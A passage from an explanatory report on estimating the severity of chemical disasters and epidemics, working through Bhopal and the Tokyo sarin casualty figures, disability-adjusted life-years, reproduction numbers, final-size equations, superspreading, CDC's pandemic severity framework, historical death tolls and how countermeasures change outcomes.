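The official toll of the Bhopal gas leak is 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries. Chemistry World also reports 15,248 deaths up to 1997, according to the state government's welfare commissioner, and an estimated 22,872 deaths up to 2010, according to survivors' organisations. It says the figures differ because they cover different periods.

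The period covered explains only part of the difference between estimates of the Bhopal death toll, because estimates for the first few days also vary. The Indian Council of Medical Research counted about 2,000 deaths in the first 72 hours, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Μποπάλ*, a Greek news report from December 2026. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days, followed by a reported 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades.

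Later deaths are hard to count because many of the people exposed would have died over those years anyway. If 1% of a group of 500,000 die in an ordinary year, about 90,000 will die within 20 years without any disaster. A 5% error in that baseline would shift the estimate of deaths from the gas by about 4,500, nearly as many as the official toll. Researchers therefore need a good comparison group to estimate how many extra people died, and even then they usually can't identify which deaths the gas caused.

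The number of people exposed is uncertain too. Gazzetta.gr gives the research council's figure as more than 521,000, which is lower than the official number of injured, even though everyone injured by the gas must have been exposed to it. The two figures probably come from different records. The official deaths and injuries total 573,587, very close to the 574,394 people registered for compensation, so the injury figure may reflect accepted claims more than medical findings.

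Nobody measured individual exposure at the time, so when an international medical commission studied survivors about ten years later, its researchers had to reconstruct it from how far people lived from the plant, how long they were exposed and what they were doing during the leak. They describe the work in *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters*.

Early casualty estimates can affect compensation for decades. The 1989 Bhopal settlement assumed 3,000 deaths and 70,000 injuries, according to Scroll.in's *Bhopal gas tragedy*. The Indian government later asked the Supreme Court to reopen it on the basis of 5,295 deaths and 527,894 injuries, and the court refused in 2023. The estimate of deaths had less than doubled, while the estimate of injuries had grown more than sevenfold. An assessor working soon after a chemical disaster should therefore expect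 the injury count to be less reliable than the death count.

These disputes don't change Bhopal's severity rating, because even 2,000 deaths would score 5 on the register's scale. The official toll is about 1% of the people exposed, so the average risk to each person was a third of the risk in the 30-death example. But the gas reached so many people that the official toll is more than 170 times the toll in that example.

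An agent that does not spread from person to person can still cause severe harm. The harm is limited to the people exposed, but in a large city that can be hundreds of thousands. A transmissible agent may do far less harm than this if its reproduction number is below 1. An assessor who gave every non-contagious agent a low rating would underrate the Bhopal gas leak.

### Harm that a death count leaves out

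Most people hurt in the Tokyo attack recovered within about a month, but some still had symptoms years later. Sugiyama and colleagues analysed health questionnaires that a support charity collected from 747 survivors between 2000 and 2009. Five years after the attack, 79% reported that their eyes tired easily, and after 14 years 78% did. Between 60% and 70% had blurred vision, compared with 2.3% of Japanese men in their forties in a national survey.

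The researchers also found that 35.1% had post-traumatic stress responses, meaning they scored above a set level on a screening questionnaire, which is not a clinical diagnosis. The rate was lower in the final year, at 25.8%, but they found no significant decline over time after adjusting for age and sex.

The 747 people were only about 12% of the survivors, and survivors with lasting symptoms had more reason to attend the charity's check-ups. If the 35.1% rate applied to all 747 and no other survivor was affected, about 260 people had a lasting stress response, which is 20 times the number who died. If the rate applied to every survivor, about 2,200 did.

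The evidence from Ghouta is much more limited. For *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta* (2026), Alhaffar, Zarzar and colleagues interviewed 14 survivors. All 14 reported lasting neurological problems such as tremors or nerve pain, 10 reported chronic breathing problems and 11 reported nightmares. The researchers had no medical records to check these accounts against, and they warn that years of war and displacement may have caused some of the illness. The interviews indicate what kinds of harm to look for, but 14 are too few to show how common those harms are.

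Bhopal's survivors still need care as well. Gazzetta.gr, citing a hospital set up for them, reports that about 150,000 of 570,000 registered victims were still active patients in 2026. The gas may not have caused all of their current illnesses, since anyone who was an adult in 1984 is now at least 60. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* describes the survivors' psychiatric trauma as well known but seriously neglected.

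Some of this harm falls on people whom the agent never reached. A parent in another city can lose a child and grieve for years. At Bhopal, about half of the women in the first three months of pregnancy miscarried, and the stillbirth rate tripled, according to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*. The number of people who suffer can therefore exceed the ceiling on how many the agent can poison or infect.

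Overloaded hospitals also add to the toll. The three hospitals near Damascus together received about 20 patients a minute. When patients arrive faster than staff can treat them, the fatality rate rises with the number of people exposed, although the basic formula treats the two as independent. Suppose 300 people fall ill, a hospital can treat 100 of them, and the fatality rate is 10% with treatment and 30% without it. The toll is then 10 + 60 = 70 deaths, compared with 30 if everyone were treated. Patients with unrelated emergencies may die too, and the formula doesn't count them.

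### Counting years instead of deaths

One way to count death and illness together is to measure both in years. Life-years lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the years each person would otherwise have lived. Years lost to disability are the number of people left ill, multiplied by how long the illness lasts and by a weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Adding the two gives the total in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life.

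The table compares three invented events. In the last one, 2,000 survivors live for 30 years with an illness that has a weight of 0.1.

| Event | Deaths | Years lost per death | Life-years lost | Years lost to disability | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly older victims | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Mostly younger victims | 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Few deaths, much lasting illness | 10 | 50 | 500 | 6,000 | 6,500 |

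Ranking the events by DALYs exactly reverses the ranking by deaths. The event with the fewest deaths ranks worst because many of its survivors are ill for a long time.

This ranking depends on the disability weight. If the weight were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the last event would total 1,100 DALYs and fall to second place. The method also counts a child's death more heavily than an older person's, which some people think is fair and others find offensive. A plain count of deaths avoids that problem but ignores survivors with damaged lungs. Reporting deaths and DALYs side by side, along with the weights, is safest because readers can then see whether a ranking depends on the weights.

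The choice of age groups can matter even when the method is agreed. In Ghouta, children accounted for 117 of the 923 deaths that Rodriguez-Llanes and colleagues counted, but at least 426 of the 1,429 in the US assessment. The US count is 55% higher in deaths, but it would be 72% higher in life-years lost if each child lost 60 years of life and each adult 35.

For Tokyo, the largest uncertainty is how many survivors stayed ill. If each of the 13 people killed lost 40 years, the deaths account for 520 lost life-years. If a lasting stress response has a disability weight of 0.1 and continues for ten years, it would add about 260 DALYs if it occurred only among survey respondents, and about 2,200 if it was equally common among all survivors. Whether death or lasting illness made up more of the harm therefore depends largely on the health of the survivors who did not answer the survey.

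## Harm that spreads from person to person

For a transmissible disease, multiplying the number of people exposed by the chance of illness and the fatality rate gives only the deaths from the first round of cases. The assessor also has to estimate how many rounds follow and how large each one is.

Both depend on the reproduction number, R. *Cellular Superspreaders*, a paper on how HIV spreads inside the body, approximates R as the number of susceptible people an infected person meets, multiplied by the chance of infecting each one. If that chance is 15%, meeting ten people gives an R of 1.5 and the outbreak grows, while meeting six gives an R of 0.9 and it shrinks. The same microbe can therefore cause an epidemic in a crowded city and die out in a thinly populated district.

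### When R is below 1

Suppose one person brings an infection into a population, perhaps after catching it abroad or from an animal. That person infects R others on average, who infect R² others between them, and so on. Including the first case, the average total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

| R | Average cases per introduction | Cases from 100 introductions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
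| 0.5 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2,000 |

Twice as many introductions still lead to twice as many cases, so the estimate works much like the one for a chemical, with a multiplier added. But the multiplier becomes very sensitive to errors in R as R approaches 1. An assessor who puts R at 0.5 when it is really 0.55 will underestimate the cases by 10%. An assessor who puts it at 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will underestimate them by half.

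### When R is above 1

With R above 1, the final-size equation estimates how far an outbreak gets if it ends only because it runs short of people to infect:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

Here z is the share of the population that catches the infection by the end of the outbreak, and R is the reproduction number at the start, when everyone is susceptible. Epidemiologists call this the basic reproduction number, R₀.

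*Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* derives the equation as follows. In a population of N people, zN catch the infection. Each of them transmits it R times on average, counting transmissions to people who have already had it. That makes RzN transmissions, or an average of Rz per person. If transmissions fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−Rz). The people who receive none escape infection. They make up a fraction 1 − z of the population, so 1 − z = exp(−Rz).

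Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the usual way to solve it is to guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. For an R of 1.5, a first guess of 1 gives 0.78, then 0.69, then 0.64, and the answer settles at about 0.58. In a city of 10 million, about 5.8 million people would catch the infection.

The table gives results for the same city at different values of R. The death counts are based on a fatality rate of 0.5% of infected people, invented for the example.

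| R at the start | Share infected | Infections | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 1.8 million | 8,800 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 3.1 million | 15,700 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 5.8 million | 29,100 |
| 2 | 80% | 8.0 million | 39,800 |
| 3 | 94% | 9.4 million | 47,000 |

If the outbreak takes off, about 5.8 million people catch the infection at an R of 1.5, whether ten travellers or a thousand bring it into the city. The toll here depends mainly on R, the fatality rate and the size of the population, and hardly at all on the number of introductions.

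Changes in R affect deaths most when R is only a little above 1. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 raises deaths by nearly 80%, while going from 2 to 3 raises them by less than 20%, because most people catch the infection either way. Deaths always rise in proportion to the fatality rate. For an agent that spreads very easily, an assessor should therefore usually put more effort into estimating the fatality rate than into refining R.

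### Immunity, behaviour and uneven mixing

The equation assumes a large, closed population in which everyone is equally susceptible and equally likely to meet everyone else. It also assumes that infection leaves people immune and that nobody changes their behaviour. Real epidemics break all of these assumptions to some degree.

Existing immunity can prevent more infections than there are immune people. Suppose 2 million of the city's 10 million people are already immune. Only 80% of an infected person's contacts can now catch the disease, so R falls from 1.5 to 1.2. About 31% of the remaining 8 million people become infected, for a total of 2.5 million instead of 5.8 million. If a third of the city were immune, R would be 1 and no large epidemic would follow. *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* extends the equation to partial immunity, where people who have recovered or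 been vaccinated can still catch the infection at a lower rate.

An epidemic that starts with nobody immune continues past that one-third mark. At that point each infected person infects only one other, but many people are infectious at once, and the infections they pass on raise the total from 33% to 58%.

People can lower R by meeting less often. If everyone in the example cut their contacts by a fifth for the whole epidemic, R would again be 1.2 and infections would fall to 3.1 million. If they went back to normal after two months, most of the city would still be susceptible and the outbreak could start growing again. A temporary change therefore delays many infections that a lasting one would prevent, although the delay can save lives if it keeps hospitals from filling up.

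People also mix unevenly. They see their families, classmates and colleagues far more than strangers, so an outbreak can run out of people to infect in one group while infecting few in another. This usually makes the true total smaller than the equation's answer for the same R, so an assessor can treat 58% as a fairly pessimistic figure for an R of 1.5.

Ma and Earn showed that having a fixed proportion of superspreaders, people who infect many more others than average, doesn't change the final size of an epidemic as long as R is the same. *Positive feedback loops exacerbate the influence of superspreaders in disease transmission* describes that result but finds that the epidemic ends up larger if the people whom superspreaders infect are themselves more likely to become superspreaders.

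### Why most introductions fade out

An R above 1 does not guarantee an epidemic, because the outbreak ends if the first few cases happen to infect nobody, as they may. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, argued that an average R hides large differences in how many people each patient infects. During the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a few patients infected dozens of others while many infected nobody.

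One model gives each infected person their own reproduction number, drawn from a range of values whose average is R. The number of people each patient infects then follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R and a second parameter, k. A small k means a few patients cause most of the spread.

For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put the dispersion parameter k at about 0.1, assuming an R of 2.5. On that estimate, about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. A systematic review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found that estimates of this share ranged from 1% to 38%, though 21 of its 26 studies reported significant variation.

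The table shows how such variation affects new outbreaks. R is 2.5 in both columns. In the first, differences between patients come only from chance (a Poisson distribution), and in the second, k is 0.1.

| | Chance differences only | Strong variation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who infect nobody | 8% | 72% |
| Single introductions that fade out | 11% | 86% |
| Chance that ten introductions all fade out | Almost zero | 22% |
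| Final size if the outbreak takes off | 89% | 89% |

When the number of people each case infects varies widely, about six in seven introductions die out, and the rest cause epidemics as large as they would without that variation. This may help explain why some countries saw few local cases after travellers first brought in COVID-19. A run of failed introductions is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't cause an epidemic.

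In a city of 10 million, a single introduction leads to almost no cases 86% of the time and to about 8.9 million infections the other 14%. The average, about 1.2 million, is a poor summary because it is far from both outcomes. Under NIST's definition, a scenario described as "an epidemic begins" already assumes the outbreak has taken off, so the 86% chance that it doesn't belongs in the likelihood estimate. If the scenario is "one infected traveller arrives", both outcomes belong in the severity estimate, and the assessor should report them separately.

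Variation also matters when R is less than 1. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* points out that large outbreaks can still occur. If R is 0.9 and k is 0.1, about 79% of introductions end with the first case. The average is still ten cases per introduction, so the other 21% must average about 45 each. A hospital that planned for ten cases would almost always prepare for too many or too few.

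### Spread before symptoms

Health officials can lower R without a vaccine or drug by isolating people with symptoms and by tracing and quarantining their contacts. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) examines when these two measures are likely to succeed. Both depend on recognising symptoms, so they work poorly when people infect others before they feel ill. The researchers judged SARS and smallpox easier to control this way than HIV and pandemic influenza, even though they classed smallpox as highly transmissible.

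Isolating patients when symptoms begin is less effective when more of the spread happens before symptoms. Suppose officials isolate every patient perfectly from that moment. R then falls to its starting value multiplied by the share of spread that happens before symptoms. If R starts at 2.5, the share must be below 40% for R to fall below 1 and the outbreak to shrink. A share of 10% gives an R of 0.25 and the outbreak soon ends, while a share of 50% gives an R of 1.25 and it continues.

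Early estimates for COVID-19 fell on both sides of that line. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that a third to a half of transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms. If the share were one third, perfect isolation would reduce R to 0.83. But isolation is never perfect, and if it stopped only 80% of the spread after symptoms began, R would be about 1.17.

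The same paper warns against using this share alone to judge whether an outbreak can be controlled, because the response changes the share. If 40 of every 100 transmissions happen before symptoms and officials halve the other 60, total transmission falls by 30%, even though the share before symptoms rises from 40% to 57%.

*The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that the timing of symptoms may also be why SARS was much easier to contain than COVID-19. SARS patients tended to show symptoms before they became infectious, which gave health workers time to isolate them. SARS killed about 800 people, while COVID-19, which is caused by a closely related virus, killed millions.

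Infections without symptoms also delay the severity estimate. *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics* found that uncertainty about presymptomatic cases alone can cause errors in predicting whether an outbreak will become major. A health ministry with five known cases may be unable to tell whether a small outbreak is ending or a large one is starting.

### A chart with two axes

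The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rates a pandemic's spread and deadliness separately. This method replaced an index that assumed 30% of Americans would fall ill and judged severity by the fatality rate among them, according to *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017). That index could not distinguish an illness that reached 10% of the population from one that reached 40%.

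*Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* (Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2013) sets out the new method, now called the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework. It rates transmissibility from 1 to 5 and clinical severity, meaning how ill infected people become, from 1 to 7. The clinical severity scale has more points because past influenza outbreaks varied more in clinical severity than in transmissibility.

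Measures on the transmissibility scale include R₀, the share of the community that falls ill, and the share of household members who catch the illness from the first case. For clinical severity, officials use the fatality rate among the ill, the share of patients who need a hospital bed, and the ratio of deaths to hospital admissions. They convert each measure to a score and take the median score for each scale. For example, an illness that affects 12% of a community scores 2, and one that affects 28% scores 5. A fatality rate of 0.01% scores 1, and 1.2% scores 7.

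Early in a pandemic, officials use a cruder version that rates each axis only as low to moderate or moderate to high, because the first data can be badly wrong. Doctors notice severe cases first, and mild ones may never be counted. In the first weeks of the 2009 influenza pandemic, confirmed US cases suggested a fatality rate of 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate. That rate would score 5 on the detailed scale, but the pandemic eventually scored 2.

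CDC's *HHS Pandemic Planning Scenarios* gives the positions of four influenza pandemics:

| Pandemic | Transmissibility (1–5) | Clinical severity (1–7) | Planning scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 5 | 7 | Very severe |
| 1957 | 4 | 4 | Moderate |
| 1968 | 4 | 3 | Moderate |
| 2009 | 3 | 2 | Seasonal range |

Modest differences in position on the two scales can mean very large differences in deaths. In 2009, about 20% of Americans fell ill and about 0.02% of those died, which is about 12,000 deaths in the 2010 US population of 309 million. An illness just inside the top band on both scales, with 25% of people ill and 1% of those dying, would kill about 770,000.

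One point on the chart can hide large differences between age groups. In 2009, 26% of Americans under 18 fell ill, but only 0.005% of those died, so they scored 5 for transmissibility and 1 for clinical severity. People over 65 scored 2 for transmissibility and 4 for severity, so a school and a nursing home would have needed different plans for the same virus.

CDC built the framework for influenza, but other researchers quickly applied it to COVID-19. *Assessing the severity of COVID-19* (Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, 2020) used early data, mostly from China. Every transmissibility measure scored 5, and the clinical severity measures scored 4 to 7. The estimated fatality rate among confirmed cases depended heavily on location, at 4.2% in Wuhan and 0.9% in the rest of China.

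These early rates probably overstated how deadly the virus was, since testing missed many mild cases. If missed cases had inflated the Wuhan rate tenfold, as happened in the US in 2009, the true rate would be 0.42%, which scores 5 instead of 7. A cautious score is therefore 5 for transmissibility and 5 to 7 for clinical severity. The health initiative Prevent Epidemics (2020) expected a pandemic that might be mild for children and severe for people over 60.

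Like other banded scales, the framework can give the same score to diseases of very different severity. Any R₀ of about 1.8 or more scores 5, and any fatality rate above 1% scores 7, so a disease that killed 20% of its patients could receive the same scores as the 1918 pandemic. The framework also has no axis for strain on hospitals. *Assessment of Influenza Severity in Bhutan by Using WHO Framework* describes a World Health Organization (WHO) framework for influenza that adds the impact on healthcare as a third measure. Still, the two axes preserve information that a single grade would lose. Officials can prepare for staff absences when an illness is mild but spreads widely, while a deadlier one that spreads slowly calls for early treatment of everyone who falls ill.

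### How many people 1918 and COVID-19 killed

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic differ by a factor of nearly six. Our World in Data compares three of them. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2018) estimated 17.4 million deaths, and Patterson and Pyle (1991) estimated 24.7 to 39.3 million. In *Updating the accounts*, Johnson and Mueller (2002) proposed about 50 million and warned that the true toll might be twice that. The table also scales each estimate to a world population of 8 billion.

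| Estimate | Deaths | Share of the 1918 world population | Same share of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreeuwenberg and colleagues | 17.4 million | 1.0% | 77 million |
| Patterson and Pyle | 24.7–39.3 million | 1.4–2.2% | 110–175 million |
| Johnson and Mueller | 50 million | 2.8% | 222 million |
| Johnson and Mueller, upper figure | 100 million | 5.6% | 444 million |

The gap exists largely because many countries kept poor records. In Japan, for example, death records give a toll of 257,000 to 481,000, but *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) compared population counts and found a loss of about 2 million people. Some of that loss may reflect births that never happened. Still, a fourfold difference in a country with a working registration system is a reason to doubt the lowest global totals.

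For COVID-19, the best measure is excess deaths, the number above what earlier trends would predict. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The excess includes COVID-19 deaths that were not recorded as such and deaths from other causes when health services were disrupted. CIDRAP's *WHO notes 15 million excess deaths over 2 COVID years* reports WHO's earlier estimate of about 15 million for the first two years.

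A severity rating is meant to include cascading effects, so 22.1 million is the better figure, while 7.0 million is a minimum for deaths from the virus itself. The larger figure exceeds the lowest estimate for 1918, but the world now has more than four times as many people. COVID-19 killed about 0.28% of the world's population. The main estimates for the 1918 pandemic are 1.0% to 2.8%, roughly 3.5 to 10 times that share.

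### The argument from heavy tails

An assessor can use the final-size equation when the agent is known, but for a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, the main evidence is the record of past epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least about 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, but a few very large epidemics raised the average to 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of all the deaths in their data, and the three largest epidemics account for nearly three-quarters.

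Data like these have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. Cirillo and Taleb argue for an extreme form, a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills at least x people falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). A larger ξ means a heavier tail. They estimate ξ at 1.62 for epidemics that kill more than about 200,000 people.

With that value, far out in the tail, an epidemic ten times as deadly is about a quarter as likely, so it adds about 2.5 times as much to the expected toll. Each tenfold step therefore adds more than the last, and the average grows without limit, as it does whenever ξ is 1 or more.

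An infinite average is impossible in practice because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb call the average "apparently" infinite and recalculate it with the world population as an upper limit. The average for epidemics above the 200,000 mark rises from 13.9 million in the records to 20.1 million, and the average for all epidemics rises from 4.9 million to about 7 million. They conclude that planners who rely on the historical average will underestimate the risk.

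Cirillo and Taleb also tested whether bad data could explain the result. They changed every toll at random by up to 20%, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that ξ stayed above 1 each time. They also removed up to seven epidemics at random and reached the same conclusion. But a 20% error is small for epidemic death tolls, since their own table gives a range of 17 million to 100 million for the 1918 pandemic. The estimate of ξ also has a standard error of 0.52, so a value below 1 is quite possible, and they acknowledge that more data could make the average finite.

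Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, accepts that a power law may fit the largest epidemics but argues that the data do not establish one. He found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fitted all 72 epidemics well. This distribution also has a heavy tail, but its average is finite. A power law fitted comparably well only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people. When Corral ran the same tests on artificial data generated from the log-normal distribution, the results looked almost identical to those for the real epidemics.

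The table uses both sets of fitted values to show why the data can't settle the dispute. Each row gives the share of epidemics that, having reached a given death toll, also reach ten times that toll.

| Step | Recorded epidemics | Cirillo and Taleb's curve | Corral's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 6 of 18 (33%) | 30% | 33% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 1 of 6 (17%) | 25% | 23% |
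| 100 million to 1 billion | 0 of 1 | 23% | 16% |

The curves differ clearly only in the last row, where the record contains a single event, and another century of data would probably not help much in telling them apart.

The disagreement matters less for severity ratings than it appears to, because on either curve the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to how bad the next large one could be. If tolls can't exceed 8 billion, Corral's fitted values imply an average of roughly 14 million deaths per epidemic, which is nearly three times the average in the records and higher than Cirillo and Taleb's figure.

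A more basic problem is that the 72 events may not belong in one set. They include the Black Death, which struck before anyone knew what caused plague, and HIV, which has killed people over many decades. The list has three plagues in Malta but few small epidemics from before 1500, probably because nobody recorded them. Their absence would make large epidemics look more common than they were. The list also counts COVID-19 at 133,500 deaths, the toll in April 2020. WHO's current estimate would make it the fifth deadliest of the 72.

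Cirillo and Taleb also argue that officials should never use epidemiological models to plan for extreme risks, because small errors in the inputs can cause huge errors in the result. This goes too far for severity ratings. A rating starts from a stated scenario, and a model is the most direct way to work out what that scenario implies. Their warning does apply to the choice of inputs, so an assessor should run the model with a range of values for R and the fatality rate and pay most attention to the worst plausible combination.

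### Whether deadly agents must spread poorly

A disease's deadliness can limit its spread, though not as reliably as some people believe. Patients who die quickly have less time to infect others, and very sick people usually stay in bed. Other people also take more care around a disease that frightens them. SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) both killed a much larger share of their known patients than COVID-19 did, but each killed fewer than 1,000 people in the counts that Cirillo and Taleb cite.

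Early death has little effect on R unless the fatality rate is very high. Suppose a patient normally infects 1.5 people over five days at a steady rate, and a patient who dies does so after three days and infects only 0.9. If 2% of patients die, R falls from 1.5 to about 1.49. If half of them die, it falls to 1.2, and the disease can still cause an epidemic. R would drop below 1 only if more than about 83% of patients died. A disease with a 2% fatality rate could therefore keep spreading and kill tens of millions of people worldwide.

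Even a very high fatality rate may not limit a disease's spread if death comes late. People with untreated HIV usually live for years and can infect others during that time. HIV has killed about 30 million people, according to Cirillo and Taleb's data. Smallpox spread readily for centuries while killing a large share of the people who caught it.

Biologists who study how diseases evolve often describe a trade-off between harm to the host and spread. This is a tendency with many exceptions, and it concerns total spread over the whole infection, so it does not imply that diseases always become mild. If most transmission happens before patients become seriously ill, later deaths barely reduce the microbe's spread. A microbe that recently entered the human population may also have had little time to adapt to it.

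The 1918 pandemic is the clearest exception among influenza pandemics, with the top score on both of CDC's axes. More recently, the virus that causes COVID-19 did not steadily become milder. WHO attributes the peak of 10.4 million excess deaths in 2021 partly to more lethal variants such as Delta, which arrived more than a year into the pandemic. An assessor should therefore estimate R and the fatality rate separately, and lower one because the other is high only if evidence about the particular disease supports doing so.

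## What changes when no countermeasure works

An assessor applying NIST's flag for agents with no reliable medical countermeasure first has to decide what "reliable" means, because a countermeasure that exists somewhere may not help patients in a particular town.

### Four conditions for a reliable countermeasure

To reduce harm, a countermeasure must exist, work against the agent, be in stock and reach people in time. If any one of these conditions fails completely, the countermeasure does not reduce harm.

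A countermeasure may exist but still be in development when an epidemic begins. The Ebola epidemic that spread across the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths by 13 September, according to *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026), published by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development. Researchers had candidate vaccines for Bundibugyo virus, the species behind the epidemic, but no licensed one. A candidate may save lives late in an epidemic if it passes its trials, but an assessor shouldn't count on it for the first few months.

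How well a product works can change during an epidemic. A 2024 review of 50 studies found that the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines were 84% to 86% effective at keeping adults out of hospital, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed*. As time passed and new variants spread, the figure fell to between 50% and 80%, depending on season and population.

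COVID-19 also showed that people die when an effective vaccine is scarce or slow to arrive. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that a year after the first public vaccination, about 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. The researchers attribute the gap to short supplies, unpredictable deliveries and people's reluctance to accept the vaccine. They estimate that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021.

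### The same product against two kinds of agent

Take the earlier example of 1,000 people exposed to an agent that doesn't spread, 30 of whom die. Suppose the local hospitals have a treatment that prevents 80% of deaths among those who get it in time. They have enough for 625 people, and staff reach 500 of them in time, so coverage is 50%. The treatment then prevents 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the deaths:

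deaths with the product = deaths without it × (1 − coverage × effectiveness)

The factor in brackets is 0.6, which lowers the toll from 30 to 18. A published rating can give this combined factor without revealing which of the four conditions is the weak one, since that detail could help an attacker.

The formula assumes that the people treated are at average risk. In the earlier version of this example, 250 heavily exposed people accounted for 27 of the deaths and the other 750 for 3. If doctors can identify the heavily exposed people and treat them first, the same 500 doses reduce deaths to about 8. If all the doses go to lightly exposed people, about 28 people still die. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths when risk varies a lot between people.

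With a transmissible agent, the result depends on whether the product stops people from catching the infection or only from dying of it. The table below uses the same city of 10 million people, with an R of 1.5, an infection fatality rate of 0.5% and 100 separate introductions.

| | Agent that does not spread, 1,000 exposed | Transmissible agent, city of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No product | 30 deaths | 29,100 deaths |
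| Product only prevents deaths | 18 deaths | 17,500 deaths |
| Product prevents infection or illness and is in place beforehand | 18 deaths | About 5 deaths |

In the last row, R falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Each introduction then leads to ten cases on average, so the city has about 1,000 cases in a series of small outbreaks instead of 5.8 million in one epidemic. The product prevents 40% of the deaths from the first agent and more than 99.9% of the deaths from the second, although its coverage and effectiveness are the same for both.

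A product stops the epidemic only if it brings R below 1. To do that, coverage multiplied by effectiveness must exceed 1 − 1/R, which is one-third when R is 1.5 and two-thirds when R is 3. When R is 3, the product in the example lowers it only to 1.8, so the epidemic still occurs. If the product fully protects 80% of recipients and does nothing for the rest, deaths fall from 47,000 to about 22,000, according to the final-size equation. This is a larger proportional reduction than the 40% for an agent that doesn't spread, because each infection prevented also prevents others. The lack of a countermeasure therefore matters most when the agent spreads, especially when a product could have stopped the spread altogether.

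### Treatment windows and the cost of delay

Many poisons do their damage within minutes or hours, so the antidote has to be in a nearby hospital, or better still in the ambulance, before anyone is poisoned. Most infections take days to make people ill, so doctors often have time to treat them first. Rabies vaccine, for example, usually works even after a bite, although the disease is almost always fatal once symptoms begin. After the anthrax letters of 2001, people who had been exposed took antibiotics to avoid falling ill.

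Suppose staff have an hour to treat a poisoning and reach 20% of the patients, but have five days to treat an infection and reach 90%. If each would kill 30 people without treatment and both treatments are 80% effective, then about 25 people die from the poisoning and about 8 from the infection.

Chemical injuries usually leave less time for treatment than infections do, but there are exceptions. Some chemicals cause lung injuries whose symptoms appear hours after exposure, and influenza drugs work best within about two days of the first symptoms. A long treatment window helps only if somebody knows about the exposure. People often notice a chemical release quickly because it makes them ill at once, but an infection may go unnoticed until the first patients reach a doctor, when part of the window has already passed.

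If an agent doesn't spread between people, the worst a delay can do is make the product too late for everyone, which returns the toll to 30. A transmissible agent keeps infecting people until the product arrives. The table shows what happens in the city if the product arrives late and immediately protects 40% of the people not yet infected.

| People already infected when protection begins | Total infections | Deaths |
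|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the 100 introductions | About 1,000 | About 5 |
| 1% | 330,000 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 1.9 million | 9,300 |
| 30% | 3.8 million | 19,100 |
| Product never arrives | 5.8 million | 29,100 |

If infections double every week at first, it takes less than a month to go from the second row to the third. In that time, the number of deaths the city can no longer prevent rises by about 7,700. Real programmes do worse, because nobody can vaccinate half a city in a day and protection takes time to develop after an injection.

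The vaccine still prevents a third of the deaths when 30% of the city has already been infected. An assessor should therefore give a late vaccine some credit, but much less than one that people receive before the outbreak.

### How many deaths COVID-19 vaccines prevented

COVID-19 is the largest real test of a late vaccine, but researchers disagree widely about how many deaths the vaccines prevented. Nobody can observe the same pandemic without vaccines, so every estimate depends on how many people researchers assume would otherwise have died.

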